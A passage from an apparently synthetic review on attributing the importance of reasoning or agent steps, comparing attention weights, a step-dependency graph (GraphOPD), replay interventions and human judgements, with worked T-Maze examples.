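| Zeroing attention in one layer | 107 | 111 | 66 | 58 |

Zeroing attention in a single layer did much worse than blocking it everywhere, which makes sense if information about a sentence reaches later text through many layers. The results don't include a random ranking, so they don't show whether the single-layer method was better than chance. The test also favours AttriCoT, which ranks units by removing them and is then scored on the effect of removing them. On a set of logic puzzles, the gap between AttriCoT and blocking attention everywhere almost vanished for two of the four models.

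AttriCoT leaves the remaining text unchanged, so its arrows represent direct effects. In the base-16 problem, removing the suggestion to convert the number to decimal would leave the whole conversion in place, so the answer 19 might remain just as likely. In the re-runs, the suggestion had a large effect because the model often didn't do the conversion without it.

### A graph of an agent's steps, checked by replay

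Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GraphOPD*, built a graph whose nodes are an agent's steps and checked it against re-runs. They used the graph in training to decide which steps should get extra guidance from a teacher, a recent copy of the agent.

Simple rules extract the arrows from the text of the episode. If step $i$ changes the state of some object and the action at step $j$ names that object, the graph has an arrow from $i$ to $j$. The arrow's weight is 1 divided by the number of steps that mention the object, so objects mentioned in many steps count for little. When the agent gets the same observation as at an earlier step, an arrow with a weight of 0.5 leads back to that step. Arrows with a weight of 0.05 connect neighbouring steps that have no other link. The method then simulates a random walk that follows the arrows and occasionally jumps to a random step. A step's score is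 higher the more time the walk spends there.

For the check, Lin and colleagues used 30 ALFWorld episodes from a trained 7-billion-parameter agent. At each of ten steps per episode, they tried four alternative actions, let the agent continue, and recorded the change in success. They compared the graph's scores with the difference between the agent's action probabilities and the teacher's, which earlier methods had used to choose steps for guidance. The last column shows how many of the steps in the top 10% by each score were also in the top 10% by effect on success.

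| Score | Rank correlation with replay | Overlap of top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency graph | 0.58 | 48% |
| Difference from the teacher | 0.34 | 41% |
| Random | −0.06 | 13% |

The correlation of 0.58 is surprisingly high given how noisy replay can be. If these replays were as noisy as Zhang's were over all steps, even a perfect score would have a correlation of only about 0.57 by the formula above. With the better repeatability that Zhang found within episodes, the limit would be about 0.77. Effects may have varied more in these episodes, which would make them easier to rank. Replaying the same 300 steps again would measure the noise.

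A high score doesn't identify the step that made success possible. Suppose an agent takes a key, looks around, and then opens a door with the key. With the published settings, the random walk spends 21% of its time on taking the key, 23% on looking around and 56% on opening the door. Taking the key gets the lowest score, even though the door can't open without it, because the walk moves forward to the steps that use earlier changes. Lin and colleagues intend this, and describe peaks in the score as points where earlier preparations come together.

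The graph and replay may agree partly because both favor later steps. The graph's scores tend to be higher for later steps, and an agent that makes a mistake late in an episode has less time to recover. Comparing the graph with a simple ranking by step number would show how much the graph adds. The check didn't include attention weights, so it doesn't show whether the graph is better than attention at finding important steps.

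Training results give some support to the graph's scores. When Lin and colleagues assigned those scores to the wrong steps, the 7-billion-parameter agent's success rate in ALFWorld fell from 91.9% to 85.9%, below the 87.5% it reached without the graph. With a 1.7-billion-parameter agent, however, shuffled scores did no worse than leaving out the graph. These comparisons used only one training run per variant.

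### Agreement with people

Attention looks far more accurate when tested against human judgement. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about what characters in stories believe and want. For 100 questions, three doctoral students marked the smallest set of sentences that determines the right answer. Zhong and colleagues then ranked each story's sentences by the attention they received in the model's last layer. In 89% of cases, the top three included every marked sentence or, if more than three were marked, were all marked sentences.

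That is well above chance. In a ten-sentence story with two key sentences, three sentences picked at random would include both about 7% of the time. But the students marked the sentences a reader needs to answer the question, and nobody tested whether they affected this model's answers. A model can attend to a key sentence and misread it, as the agent with the microwave did.

In a separate experiment, Zhong and colleagues changed a few words in the stories so that the correct answer flipped. The model's accuracy fell only from 89% to 81% on one set of stories and from 90% to 85% on another. It must usually have used the changed words, since ignoring them would have produced the old answer. But GPT-5 chose which words to change, without using the model's attention weights. An experiment could connect the two results by altering the sentences that received the most attention in some stories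 and equally long sentences that received little attention in others.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, give more evidence that a step's text can be a poor guide to its effect. They re-ran a reasoning model 50 times from each step and measured how much the step changed the chance of reaching the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice suspected an error. The first time, it decided to check how it had set up the problem, and the chance did not change. The second time, it suspected the coordinates of one point, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

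Du and colleagues also asked language models to pick out the steps with large effects from the text alone. Capable models did better than a simple baseline but much worse than the best score possible given the noise in the re-runs. Training a model for this task helped a lot on responses that ended in a wrong answer, but much less on correct ones. People might do better or worse than these models.

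### One maze agent with several correct answers

Low correlations can also occur when every measure is exact. Suppose an agent walks through a ten-step T-Maze, seeing the cue at step 1 and turning at step 10. The goal is on either side equally often, and the agent follows the cue 95% of the time. A first-layer attention head copies the cue into step 4's vector. At step 10, a second-layer head puts 92% of its attention on step 4 and 1% on each of the other eight earlier steps.

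As in the earlier example of a copied cue, the second-layer map highlights step 4, where the agent saw only corridor. Replacing that view with another view of the corridor would change nothing. In an episode where the cue was "up", swapping the cue at step 1 would lower the probability of turning up from 0.95 to 0.05. Blocking the second layer's attention to step 4 would leave the agent guessing, because the copied cue would no longer reach the junction.

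An investigator with 2,000 recorded episodes would see the following:

| Cue | Turn | Episodes | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | 950 | 950 |
| Up | Down | 50 | 0 |
| Down | Down | 950 | 950 |
| Down | Up | 50 | 0 |

The success rate is 0.95 for either cue, so the cue and success look unrelated. The turn and success also look unrelated, as they did in the earlier T-Maze recordings that left out the cue. Each one's connection to success appears only when the investigator holds the other fixed. Among episodes in which the agent turned up, success is certain if the cue was "up" and impossible if it was "down". The PC algorithm starts by removing links between variables that are unrelated on their own, so it would find no causes of success. The rule that Yu and colleagues used holds all the other variables fixed, so it would find arrows to success from both the cue and the turn.

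The arrow from the cue would still be slightly wrong, because the reward depends on where the goal is. The cue indicates the goal's location only because the two always match in the recordings. Interventions can separate them, as in the opening T-Maze example. Success falls to 0.05 if the experimenter swaps only the cue, but stays at 0.95 if the goal changes with it.

Replaying the episode with different actions gives another ranking of the steps. In an episode that succeeded, forcing the opposite turn at step 10 lowers the probability of success from 1 to 0, so the turn has an effect of 1. Making the agent wait at step 4 has no effect on success if the agent has a step to spare. Changing the action at step 1 would not reveal that the cue mattered, because the agent received the cue whatever it did.

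| Measure | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Second-layer attention at the junction | 92% on step 4 | Where does this head get its information? |
| Swap the cue and look at the turn | Probability of turning up falls from 0.95 to 0.05 | Does the cue change the agent's next action? |
| Swap only the cue and look at the outcome | Success falls from 0.95 to 0.05 | Does what the agent saw change the outcome? |
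| Move the goal and the cue together | Success stays at 0.95 | Does the side of the goal change the outcome once the agent has responded? |
| Force the other turn in a successful episode | Success falls from 1 to 0 | Does the final action change the outcome? |
| Compare cues in the recordings | Success is 0.95 for both | Does the cue alone predict success? |
| Compare cues after the same turn | Success is 1 for one cue and 0 for the other | Does the reward depend on whether the turn matches the cue? |

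Attention weight is highest at step 4, changing what the agent sees has the largest effect at step 1, and changing what it does has the largest effect at step 10. Over the nine steps before the junction, the rank correlation between the attention weights and the effect of changing each observation is −0.13. More re-runs wouldn't raise this correlation, because neither measure contains noise.
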